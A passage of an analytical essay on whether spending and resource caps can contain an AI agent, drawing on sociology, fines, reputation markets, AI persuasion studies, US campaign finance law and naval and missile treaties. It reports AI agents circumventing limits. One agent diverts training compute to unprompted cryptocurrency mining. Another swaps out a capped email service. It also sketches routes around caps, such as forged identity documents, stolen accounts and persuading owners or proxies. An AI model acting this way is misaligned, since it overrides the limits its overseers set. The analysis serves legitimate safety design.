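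Qu and colleagues interpret two benchmarks of paid work, one built from real freelance projects, as evidence that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks. They add that most such benchmarks give the agent one isolated task at a time. Those benchmarks supply the work, whereas the agents in the 72-hour trial had to find someone willing to pay and failed to. An agent with a steady source of assignments might already turn compute into money at a profit, but one that has to build a business from nothing probably cannot yet do so reliably.

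### Who is allowed to make the exchange

A firm with a bank account and a credit record can rent a GPU within minutes, pay at the end of the month and sign a contract that protects it from rising prices. An agent without a legal identity can do none of these things. It has to pay in advance, usually at the spot price, which rose twice as fast as the price of two-year contracts in 2026.

Identity checks were already an obstacle in 2025, when Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested in *RepliBench* whether agents could copy themselves and keep running without help. They gave five models 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights (the file of parameters needed to run it), installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least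 once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions. The models could start servers at cloud providers but struggled with "know your customer" checks, in which a bank or provider verifies a customer's identity.

One success in ten attempts may be enough for an agent that can keep retrying a technical step, but it is much less useful against a bank that closes the application after one failed check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, and newer models are better at the technical steps, but skill alone does not get an agent past an identity check. Even a capable agent would need forged documents, a stolen account or a person willing to act for it.

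An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it. Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and some cloud providers that accept it. However, they point out that if an agent's software runs on a single host, that host can shut it down no matter how much money it has.

Mining is also more attractive to an agent that does not pay for the chips, because the low return matters little to it. The agent needs no customer, invoice or proof of identity, because the network pays any miner that does the work. ROME, an agent that a team linked to Alibaba was training, diverted training compute to cryptocurrency mining although nobody had prompted it to.

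Besides identity checks, agents face a shortage of customers. In the 72-hour trial, the researchers supplied bank accounts, payment processing and email addresses, but the agents still earned nothing. An agent without such accounts would have to overcome both barriers.

### What a provider's spending limit stops

Cloud providers have begun to offer hard spending limits, which cut off a service once the bill reaches a set amount, whereas soft limits only trigger a warning. *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) argues that hard limits should be the default, because a service set up by an agent can run up a bill of thousands of dollars overnight. In July, Google Cloud introduced a monthly cap on specific services within a project. In September, Amazon Web Services announced a monthly limit that pauses a project for that month, initially for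 a small group of customers.

Such a limit stops a runaway loop, and it also stops a competent agent from buying more from that provider, as long as the agent cannot change the setting. Willison would let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly labelled box. That is sensible for a human customer, but an agent with full access to the account could tick the box too.

The limit does not cover purchases from other providers, and a cap on one service may leave the rest of the project uncapped. The limit also resets each month, so $1,000 a month allows $12,000 over a year. It does not detect an agent that misuses compute someone has already paid for, because a server rented for a fixed fee costs the same whether it trains a model or mines cryptocurrency.

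The amount of computing that a dollar limit allows also changes with prices. The same budget buys 69 percent more tokens after a 41 percent fall in token prices, and 22 percent fewer GPU-hours after a 28 percent rise in B200 rents. An owner who wants to limit the amount of computing, not just the bill, has to set the limit in tokens or GPU-hours.

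## Conversions involving trust, knowledge and influence

Trust, knowledge and influence usually have no market price, unlike compute and electricity, and an actor that wants them has to do more than pay. It may have to study for years, keep its promises or hold other people's attention. Converting other resources into these, or these into others, often loses some of the value, and some conversions cannot be reversed.

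### Money, education and connections

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave the best-known account of these conversions in the essay *The Forms of Capital*, published in English in 1986. Economic capital is money and property. Cultural capital is what a person has learned, together with the books, instruments and qualifications that go with it. Social capital is the help a person can expect from relatives, friends and fellow members of a group.

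Bourdieu thought that people could derive cultural and social capital from money, but only with further labour. A rich person can buy a painting in an afternoon but needs years to learn to appreciate it. Bourdieu compared this learning to getting a suntan, which nobody can do on someone else's behalf. Money helps indirectly by buying time, as when a family turns income into education by supporting a child until the age of 25. Connections also take time. Someone who hopes for a favour from an influential acquaintance has to keep up the acquaintance long beforehand, visiting and giving presents without asking for anything in return, because a present that arrives with a request looks like a bribe.

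These conversions are risky because nobody guarantees them. A friend may not return a favor, and the giver cannot sue. A degree loses value if too many other people earn the same one. Bourdieu observed that hiding the economic side of a transfer tends to increase the risk of loss. For example, parents who pay for an expensive school instead of leaving their child a house in a will run the risk that the child fails the exams.

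Bourdieu proposed labour-time, in a broad sense, as the common measure of all three kinds of capital. It would count both the work stored in a form of capital and the work of converting it. A joint cap needs a common unit like this, but Bourdieu gave no way to calculate it, and two people can spend the same number of hours on a friendship with very different results. In *Distinction*, Bourdieu added that groups rich in money and groups rich in education fight over the exchange rate between the two, so a regulator who fixed the weights would be taking a side.

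People have to do their own learning, but an operator can copy a trained AI model in minutes. Copying the model does not earn anyone's gratitude, and the people who deal with the copy still take just as long to decide whether to trust it.

### Whether power can be exchanged like money

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963) that power circulates through a society much as money does. People accept a banknote, though it is useless in itself, because they expect others to accept it. Similarly, they obey an official because they regard the official's decisions as binding. The official rarely needs to use force, which backs power as gold once backed banknotes. Parsons also thought power could grow through credit. Voters give leaders authority without specifying what they want in return, and leaders make more commitments than they could honour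 all at once, just as a bank lends more than it keeps in its vault.

The political scientist David Baldwin disputed the comparison between power and money in *Money and Power* (1971) and *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). Power has no equivalent of money, which is a standard measure of value that almost every seller accepts. The owner of an oil field can sell oil and build a factory with the proceeds, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack, in Baldwin's example, would struggle to turn that ability into leadership of the Third World. The means of influencing one party on one issue may be useless with another party or on another issue. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much power an actor has without saying over whom and to do what.

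Parsons's account works best inside an institution whose members all recognise the same offices. In a parliament, for example, a party leader can offer support for one bill in exchange for support for another. Baldwin's account fits better between states, or between a company and the public. Robert Art replied in the 1990s that military strength is more widely useful than Baldwin allowed, because a state that protects its allies can ask them for trade concessions. But the protector has to bargain with each ally, and what it can get depends on how much that ally needs protection.

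If Baldwin is right, a regulator cannot cap power as such, because power has no unit to count it in. This would also weaken the convertibility objection, because an actor that lost one source of influence could not simply replace it with an equivalent amount of another, as it could exchange a capped currency for a different one.

### Selling knowledge

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes the main obstacle to selling knowledge. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterward.

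Suppose an engineer knows how to save a factory $100,000. The manager hears many such offers and has learned that one in ten works. Before hearing the idea, the manager should therefore pay at most $10,000 for it. If the engineer explains the idea to prove its worth, the manager can use it without paying. An engineer whose idea works therefore loses at least 90 percent of its value in the sale, unless something else reassures the manager.

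A patent allows the engineer to explain the idea and still charge for its use. Arrow doubted that the law could protect information completely, partly because employees take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. The engineer could also ask for a share of the savings, but would then have to trust the manager's accounts or be able to go to court. An AI agent without a legal identity could do neither by itself. But AI could make the sale easier if the buyer sent an agent to inspect the idea, report what it was worth and then delete it. The engineer would need some way to check the deletion.

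An engineer who sells a factory a cost-saving idea still has the idea and can sell it again to a second factory. Adding up holdings therefore works badly for anything that people can copy. The engineer does lose exclusivity, and if the two factories compete, their lower costs will push down prices and reduce what the idea is worth to each of them. The sale also cannot be reversed, because the buyer cannot unlearn the idea. Knowledge is unusually convenient for a seller under a cap on money held, who can keep it outside the cap and sell another copy whenever the cap leaves room for the proceeds.

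### What a fine did to an obligation

Trust can break down when someone puts a price on it. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. The contract included no penalty for lateness.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without giving a reason. Averages from the published weekly counts show what happened:

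| Period | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, fine in force | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness more than doubled under the fine and did not fall when the centres removed it. By weeks 13 to 16, an average centre was collecting about 195 shekels ($53) a week in fines, and parents had lost most of their restraint about arriving late.

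Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and feared something serious, such as losing their place. They could infer from the fine that nothing worse would follow. The second is that the fine changed which norm applied. Parents had treated the teacher's patience as a kindness that they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini summed up the lasting effect as "once a commodity, always a commodity".

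Four weeks is too short to show that the old restraint was permanently gone. Fines also do not always increase lateness at first. When a French city fined parents for collecting their children late, delays fell. That city charged more for longer delays and higher incomes, explained the burden on staff, and could exclude a child as a last resort. In online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, people said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and returned to their original answers once it was removed. The Haifa result is therefore a good example of a conversion that proved hard to reverse, but it does not establish a general law about fines.

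### What a good reputation is worth

An online seller's reputation is easier to price. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) worked with a vintage postcard dealer with a feedback score above 2,000 and a single negative comment. The dealer put together 200 matched pairs of lots and listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under the established name and the other under one of seven new names with no history. The descriptions, postage and service were the same for both.

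In the 198 usable pairs, buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1 percent more. It sold 63 percent of its lots, against 56 percent for the new names. At the median price of $14.99, the premium came to about $1.23 per lot, so a dealer who sold 30 lots a week would earn roughly $1,900 more a year. The premium only just passed a one-sided significance test. Earlier customers may explain some of it, since they accounted for 24 percent of the bidding on the established name's lots and 11 percent on the others.

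A dealer who uses a reputation honestly earns the 8.1 percent premium and keeps the reputation. A dishonest seller could convert it into money much faster by taking payments and sending nothing, but only until complaints accumulated. A seller who starts again under a new name also loses the premium, since a new eBay account has a score of zero. Where a platform limits each account, losing 8 percent may be a small sacrifice compared with the gain from getting round the limit.

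Sellers also try to buy reputation. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting paid reviewers in private Facebook groups. After recruitment began, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of reviews nearly doubled and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. To check that the reviews caused the extra sales, the study compared these products with others whose sellers had bought reviews around March 2020, when Amazon was deleting reviews on a large scale. By this comparison, the reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16 percent.

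The ratings began to fall after two weeks. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, the average dropped from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, as disappointed customers left one-star ratings. Money can therefore buy the appearance of trust quickly, but the seller has to keep paying to maintain it, and lasting trust seems to require good products as well.

### Turning conversation into money and votes

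Influence has become easier to produce, because AI systems can now persuade people in text better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including world-champion debaters. The last experiment tested fundraising. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some had talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to one of 18 professional canvassers whose firm had raised funds for that charity for years, and some to an AI about an unrelated subject.

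Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Both cost far more than they raised. Canvassers earned £140 an hour, so ten minutes of their time cost £23. Claude's time cost far less, but the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2 for ten minutes of attention. The £1 limit on donations made a profit impossible, and the results might differ if larger gifts were allowed. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI's main expense in raising money would be finding people willing to listen.

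Influence is also hard to store. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their political experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating. A persuader who wants to keep the benefit has to convert the influence into something durable, such as a payment or a signature, before it fades.

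In one of these experiments, the researchers also tested what amounts to a cap. They made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, to match the debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points, from about 14. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The AI did not make up for the lost volume in another way within a conversation. Outside an experiment, it could hold many more conversations at once, and a limit on message length would not prevent that.

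Covert persuasion has produced much smaller effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this version had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

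*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, which helps to explain the gap. If an open conversation moves opinion by 21 points but only one voter in a hundred agrees to have it, average opinion moves by about a fifth of a point. The hidden chatbot did not need anyone's agreement, but it had to wait for users to bring up the subject.

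Trust matters at the second step. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, the most effective warning that a chatbot might be biased reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 percent. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. That conclusion is too general, since successful covert influence would be hard to observe, but the field experiment supports the narrower point that skill in persuasion cannot replace access to an audience.

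### Blocking exchanges instead of limiting holdings

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed blocking certain exchanges instead of limiting holdings. He objected less to large differences in wealth than to money bringing its owners everything else, including office, favourable verdicts and better schools. Under his proposal, a rich person may own more yachts than anyone else but may not buy a judge's decision. He argued that limits on holdings would need constant enforcement, because ordinary trade soon makes equal holdings unequal again. The state would have to become very powerful to keep correcting them, and people would then compete to control the state.

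Walzer listed 14 blocked exchanges, including the sale of people, political offices, criminal justice and exemptions from military service. The United States allowed the last of these during the Civil War, when an 1863 law let drafted men pay $300 to avoid serving. Walzer thought this turned a shared duty into something for sale, much as the fine in Haifa later did on a small scale.

One objection to banning the exchange of money for influence is that people will make the exchange in secret. Suppose an official will sell a building permit for $10,000, and a buyer has a one in five chance of being caught and paying a penalty of $250,000. The expected penalty is $50,000, which brings the expected cost of the permit to $60,000. That deters a builder to whom the permit is worth $40,000, but not one to whom it is worth $500,000. The ban is therefore weakest against those with the most to gain,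 who are often the ones it was meant to restrain. Buyers can also avoid the banned exchange. Someone forbidden to buy votes, for example, may be able to pay for advertising that wins them.

Walzer's defenders can reply that a ban makes a conversion more lossy even when it fails to stop it, because the exchange has to be secret. The seller cannot advertise, neither side can ask a court to enforce the deal, and either may later blackmail the other. A regulator can also raise the penalty for buyers who stand to gain more. Limits on holdings lead to secrecy too, since people can hide what they may not own or put it in a relative's name. This reply seems right where a forbidden exchange leaves some trace, such as a payment or a suspicious decision. It is less convincing for favours between friends, which may involve no payment or explicit agreement.

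Software can enforce a blocked exchange more strictly than a court can. Zhu and Wang's budget system, for example, prevents an AI agent from trading between dollars and units of risk. The agent could still get around the block by persuading a person to make the purchase for it.

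## How money moved around campaign finance limits

For half a century, US law has let people spend as much as they like to influence federal elections, but give only a few thousand dollars to any one candidate. Federal elections are therefore a long test of capping one channel for money while leaving others open, among people with the money and lawyers to look for ways around the cap.

### A cap on giving without a cap on spending

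After the Watergate scandal, Congress first tried to cap both contributions and spending. A 1974 law let an individual give a candidate at most $1,000 per election. It also limited what candidates could spend, and what anyone else could spend to support or oppose them. *Developing Empirical Evidence for Campaign Finance Cases* (Ferguson and Lee, 2016) recounts that the law would have made it a crime to place a single quarter-page advertisement about a candidate in a big-city newspaper.

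In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the caps on contributions but struck down the caps on spending. It reasoned that a large contribution can buy a favour from a candidate, while independent spending, done without consulting the candidate, does not corrupt in this way. It also reasoned that limiting independent spending would restrict free speech more severely than limiting contributions.

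After the ruling, candidates could spend without limit but could accept only $1,000 from each donor. A candidate who wanted $1 million could no longer get it from ten people giving $100,000 each, and needed at least 1,000 donors. One former congressman estimated that fundraising took up 80 percent of his time. A donor willing to spend $100,000 to help a candidate still had $99,000 after giving the maximum, and could spend it elsewhere.

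### The hydraulic thesis

In *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999), the legal scholars Issacharoff and Karlan gave the best-known account of where political money goes when the law limits it. They called their account "hydraulic" in two senses. The first is that political money, like water, has to go somewhere. People spend on politics because they care about the outcome and think money affects it, and a cap doesn't remove either reason.

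The second sense is that money is part of a larger system, so a cap also changes how people use the money. Candidates and parties have to take positions on many issues and appeal to a broad public. A group that spends independently can campaign on one issue and never has to compromise. Issacharoff and Karlan therefore feared that tighter limits on candidates and parties would make politics more extreme and less accountable, even if the total amount of money stayed the same.

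Issacharoff and Karlan also write that many donors give to please politicians as well as to sway voters, and that some give to both sides. Independent spending serves these donors badly because it can annoy both the opponent and the candidate it supports, who loses control of the message. This made donors reluctant to spend independently, although Issacharoff and Karlan expected them to do so if the other routes closed. In Wisconsin, independent spending rose sharply after new contribution limits took effect in the 1990s.

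### The routes around the cap

Political parties were the first large route around the limits. Federal limits covered money for federal campaigns, but parties could also raise unlimited "soft money" for purposes such as party building and state elections. The national parties raised about $500 million of it for the 2000 elections. In 2002, Congress banned national parties from raising soft money.

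Issue advertising was a second route. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court had read the spending rules as covering only advertisements that expressly told people how to vote, to avoid restricting general political debate. A group could get around the rules by attacking a candidate's record and ending with "call Senator Smith" instead of "vote against Senator Smith". The distinction meant little in practice, since candidates' own advertisements seldom told people how to vote either. Congress tried to close this route too in the 2002 law, which restricted companies and unions from paying for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election.

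Two court decisions in 2010 opened a much wider route around the limits. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban on independent election spending by companies and unions. In *SpeechNow*, an appeals court then ruled that groups that only spend independently may accept donations of any size. These groups are called super PACs (super political action committees). The table uses figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, as reported in *By the Numbers* (Meyers and Mayersohn, 2025) and on the Election Law Blog. It also uses counts for 2026 from Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) and PaidForPolitics' *Outside money in the 2026 elections*.

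| Election | Spending by outside groups | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $574 million | All outside spending |
| 2010 | $204 million | Independent expenditures only |
| 2012 | $1.3 billion | All outside spending |
| 2016 | $1.48 billion | Independent expenditures only |
| 2018 | At least $1.18 billion | Independent expenditures, before final reports |
| 2020 | $3.3 billion | All outside spending |
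| 2024 | Nearly $4.5 billion | All outside spending |
| 2026 | $3.2 to $3.7 billion | House and Senate races only |

By Semblen's count, outside groups spent more on the 2026 races than the $3.33 billion the candidates raised. In one Manhattan congressional race, groups aligned with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI spent $27 million, according to Fortune (2026). An individual could give a candidate in that race at most $7,000 across the primary and general elections.

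Giving to a super PAC is often a close substitute for making a capped contribution to a candidate. In a report for a court case, Braseth (2025) found that 305 of the 745 super PACs active in 2024 supported only one candidate. Those 305 accounted for 47 percent of all super PAC spending. Super PACs are not allowed to coordinate their advertisements with the candidate, but campaigns get around this by posting their preferred messages on public web pages, where the groups can read them.

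The last way around the limits is help in kind. Some of this help counts as a contribution, such as paying a candidate's pollster after consulting the campaign. But unpaid volunteer work does not count, and campaigns and outside groups can trade voter data if each side gives fair value. In 2024, the Federal Election Commission, which administers these rules, also advised a group called Texas Majority PAC that it could coordinate paid door-to-door canvassing with candidates, because canvassers' scripts and leaflets are not "public communications", the category its coordination rules cover. Donald Trump's campaign then relied on outside groups, including Elon Musk's America PAC, for much of its canvassing that year. A donor who could give the campaign only a few thousand dollars could therefore pay for unlimited canvassing planned with the campaign.

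### What *NRSC v. FEC* changed

Until 2026, the law also capped what a party could spend in coordination with its candidates. For most House candidates the limit was $65,300, and for a presidential candidate in 2024 it was about $32 million. The main defence of these caps was that they prevented donors from getting around contribution limits by giving money to a party, which would use it to pay the candidate's bills.

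On 30 June, the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026), usually shortened to *NRSC v. FEC*, struck down the caps by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent traced the route that this opened:

1. A presidential candidate sets up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and 50 state parties.
2. A donor writes the committee one cheque for $551,300. This is the sum of the legal maximums: $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party.
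3. The committee divides the money among its members.
4. The state parties pass their shares to the national party, which the law allows without limit. In one case that Kagan cites, Alaska's Republicans received nearly $2.7 million and sent the same sum to the national party that day.
5. The national party pays the candidate's bills.

Each payment stays within its own cap, yet the candidate can benefit from almost 79 times the individual limit. The old rules blocked the last step. In the case, a campaign produced an advertisement and then sent the party the invoice, and the party replied, "Received. Will process."

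An earlier rule would have stopped the donor at the second step. Until 2014, the law capped the total that one person could give to all federal candidates and parties. The cap for the 2013–14 elections was $123,200, of which up to $48,600 could go to candidates and up to $74,600 to parties and other political committees. The Court struck down the cap in *McCutcheon* and said it was unrealistic to think that anyone would write a $500,000 cheque to a committee made up of a candidate and most of the state parties. Both presidential candidates had such committees in 2024, and several donors gave the maximum.

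Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion in *NRSC v. FEC* accepted that the government may prevent circumvention of contribution limits, but held that other rules already did enough to prevent it. If a donor tells a party to spend a gift on a particular candidate, the gift counts towards the cap on gifts to that candidate. Parties also have to disclose what they receive and spend. Most states largely let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office, and no evidence had emerged that this led to corruption. Kagan replied that the donor need not give any instructions, because the committee has the candidate's name on it, and that disclosure reveals the size of a gift but not what the candidate promised for it.

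Kagan has the better argument on whether the contribution cap still limits anything. The evidence from the states concerns corrupt deals, but money could pass freely through parties without such deals. The majority's position is best understood as accepting some circumvention of the cap to protect free speech. The majority's test also makes it hard for lawmakers to respond when money moves, because they have to show that each new cap is necessary in addition to the existing ones, and they usually cannot show that before the money has moved.

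The majority made its own hydraulic argument, that the party caps had helped shift power to outside groups. It noted that PACs raised $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle and parties only $2.7 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the PAC total includes online platforms that pass small donations on to candidates. In *NRSC v. FEC*, Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) expect that the ruling may make parties more attractive to donors. The ruling came only four months before the 2026 elections, so fundraising totals from that cycle are weak evidence of whether money will flow back to parties.

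### How much of the money came back

In *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* (2015), the political scientists La Raja and Schaffner studied campaign finance laws across the 50 states. They argue that limits mostly redirect money, and that limits on parties in particular push it towards outside groups and contribute to polarization. They recommend letting parties raise and spend more. The wide variation in state rules makes the comparison useful, but states choose their own rules, and those that limit parties may differ in other ways that encourage outside groups.

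La Raja and Schaffner also cite a 2003 study that found that election spending had grown roughly in line with the US economy, regardless of the law. If that were still true, loosening a cap should change where money goes but not how much there is, but spending since 2008 suggests that the total also rises. Total spending on federal elections was $5.3 billion in 2008, including $0.6 billion from outside groups. In 2024 the total was at least $13 billion, based on the Roosevelt Institute's estimate that the $2.6 billion spent by billionaires and their families was nearly 20 percent of it. Over that period, the economy roughly doubled in dollar terms and outside spending grew almost eightfold. All other spending rose from $4.7 billion to at least $8.5 billion, nearly in line with the economy, so the new outside money mostly added to what candidates and parties were spending rather than replacing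 it. Closer elections and larger fortunes may explain some of the increase, but the old limits had probably kept a good deal of money out.

A cap can work for a long time if the alternatives are legal but inconvenient. *Buckley* had for decades allowed any rich person to spend unlimited sums independently. Yet in 2008, according to Meyers and Mayersohn, the 100 largest donors together gave only $80.9 million, or 1.5 percent of all spending. Their share has since settled at 14 to 16 percent. Few people had wanted to run their own advertising campaign, but independent spending became popular once they could write a cheque to a professional group.

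Companies were even slower to spend after *Citizens United*, although many people had expected them to take the lead. Fortune (2020) reported that they had supplied less than 10 percent of outside groups' funds in each election since the ruling. Corporate spending then reached $646 million in the 2026 cycle, 40 percent more than the previous record, according to Public Citizen (2026). Cryptocurrency, online betting and large technology companies led the increase.

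Companies may also buy influence in ways that don't appear in election reports. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), the economists Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi found that corporate foundations gave more to charities in a politician's district when the politician sat on committees that mattered to the company. They estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, a sum 2.5 times as large as the companies' PAC contributions. This shows that companies have a substitute for PAC contributions, but it doesn't show that the caps led them to use it. Most corporate PAC donations fall well below the legal limit, so many of these companies could have given candidates more.

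There is some evidence that caps affect who wins, which they would not do if money could always get round them without loss. *Citizens United* also overrode bans on corporate election spending in about half the states. The economists Klumpp, Mialon and Williams compared those states with the rest in *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), and found that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a seat in a state's lower house by about 4 percentage points. Issacharoff and Karlan themselves mention Minnesota, where strict spending limits, publicly funded debates and a lack of independent spending helped the former wrestler Jesse Ventura to become governor in 1998. In Wisconsin the same year, Senator Russell Feingold voluntarily limited his own campaign's money and fell in the polls, until the national party and an environmental group paid for advertisements that helped to save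 his seat.

Money routed around the cap loses some of its value. Before an election, broadcasters have to offer candidates their lowest advertising rates, but they can charge outside groups more. If a slot costs a candidate $500 and a super PAC $1,500, the super PAC gets only a third as much advertising for its money. That loss would matter a great deal to a donor with $10,000 to spend. But a donor who gives a super PAC $10 million still buys as much advertising as the candidate could with $3.3 million, which is 476 times what the cap allows. Losing value in conversion therefore protects a cap much better against actors of modest means than against very rich ones.

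### What carries over to an AI agent

US campaign finance law caps transfers to particular recipients but not donors' own wealth. Its history is therefore good evidence about rules that cover only one channel, such as a spending limit at one cloud provider, and weaker evidence about a cap on everything an agent holds. The 1974 law, which limited spending as well as giving, might have worked better, but the Supreme Court struck down the spending limits before they could be tested. Britain limits spending by candidates, parties and outside campaigners, and a party contesting every seat in Great Britain in 2024 could spend only about £34 million on its national campaign. Britain also bans paid political advertising on television, so the caps are not the only reason campaign spending stays low.

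Donors are also thousands of separate people rather than a single optimiser. They disagree, dislike inconvenience and care about their reputations, and these traits kept the independent route little used for more than 30 years. A competent AI agent may have none of these traits. During the 72-hour business trial, one agent replaced its capped email service with two others.

An AI agent has no constitutional right to spend, so its owner, unlike Congress, can close a new route around a cap on the day it appears, without proving that the extra limit is necessary. But besides looking for gaps in the rules, parties and donors sued to have the rules removed, as in *SpeechNow*, *McCutcheon* and *NRSC v. FEC*. Similarly, an agent may be able to persuade its owner to raise a cap.

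## How states substituted around arms limits

Arms treaties, unlike US election law, cap what the actor itself may hold. A navy also has a single budget, engineers whose job is to build the strongest fleet the rules allow, and the ability to plan ten or twenty years ahead. It therefore resembles a capable agent under an enforced cap more closely than political donors do.

### From battleships to cruisers

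After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were each planning large new fleets of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped that race. It fixed the three countries' capital-ship tonnage in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and barred new ones for ten years (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991).

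The treaty did not limit the number of warships of 10,000 tons or less with guns no larger than eight inches. Hall (1982) explains why in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*. Britain wanted enough cruisers to protect its trade routes, however few other navies had, and most navies had a surplus of small ships from the war. Leaving those ships out made the deal on battleships easier to reach.

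Designers then set out to build the most powerful ship that the capital-ship rules did not cover. The result was the "Washington cruiser", which displaced just under 10,000 tons and carried eight-inch guns. By early 1930, Britain and Australia had built or ordered 15 such heavy cruisers and Japan had 12, while the US Congress had authorised 23. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan.

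Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) gives the capital-ship tonnage that each country gave up in 1922. The London limits show how much of it came back as heavy cruisers:

| Navy | Capital ships given up, 1922 | Heavy cruisers allowed, 1930 | Cruisers as a share of tonnage given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 771,000 tons | 180,000 tons | 23% |
| Britain | 591,000 tons | 146,800 tons | 25% |
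| Japan | 415,000 tons | 108,400 tons | 26% |

Arms Control Wonk seems to overstate the case when it calls the ten-year building holiday a fiction because competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. Only about a quarter of the tonnage returned as heavy cruisers, and a cruiser was a poor replacement for a battleship, since its eight-inch shells weighed about an eighth as much as a battleship's 16-inch shells. The tonnage comparison does make the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was, because many of the scrapped battleships were old and the table leaves out submarines and smaller ships.

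Hall judges that the Washington cruisers were of little use in the Second World War, which had few of the gun duels they were designed for. This judgment is harsh on the Japanese cruisers, which led the force that sank four Allied heavy cruisers in one night off Savo Island in 1942.

The Washington Treaty counted aircraft carriers only if they displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan began building one designed to displace about 8,000. The London Treaty closed this gap by redefining a carrier to include ships of any displacement, but it left a smaller one by exempting surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan loaded ships of that size with so many weapons that one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934. About 100 of the crew died, and the navy had to rebuild other top-heavy ships.

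### More warheads on the same launchers

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles, part of the package known as SALT I. The agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning silos for intercontinental missiles and launch tubes on submarines. The United States had 1,054 silos and 656 tubes, or 1,710 launchers in all.

The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries were developing missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). By the late 1970s, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. If each of the other 664 missiles counts as one warhead, the total is

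550 × 3 + 496 × 10 + 664 = 7,274

The United States could aim at more than four times as many targets as it had launchers. The Soviet Union followed with larger missiles. The heaviest was the SS-18, and the missiles in its 308 launchers could eventually carry a total of 3,080 warheads.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) describes MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads, as a way for both sides to compensate for SALT I's curbs on missile numbers. MIRVs did have that effect, but the United States had first tested them in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, before SALT I was signed, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. SALT I is therefore weak evidence that caps cause substitution, but much better evidence that capping missiles does not limit the warheads they carry.

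### A weapon the drafters left out

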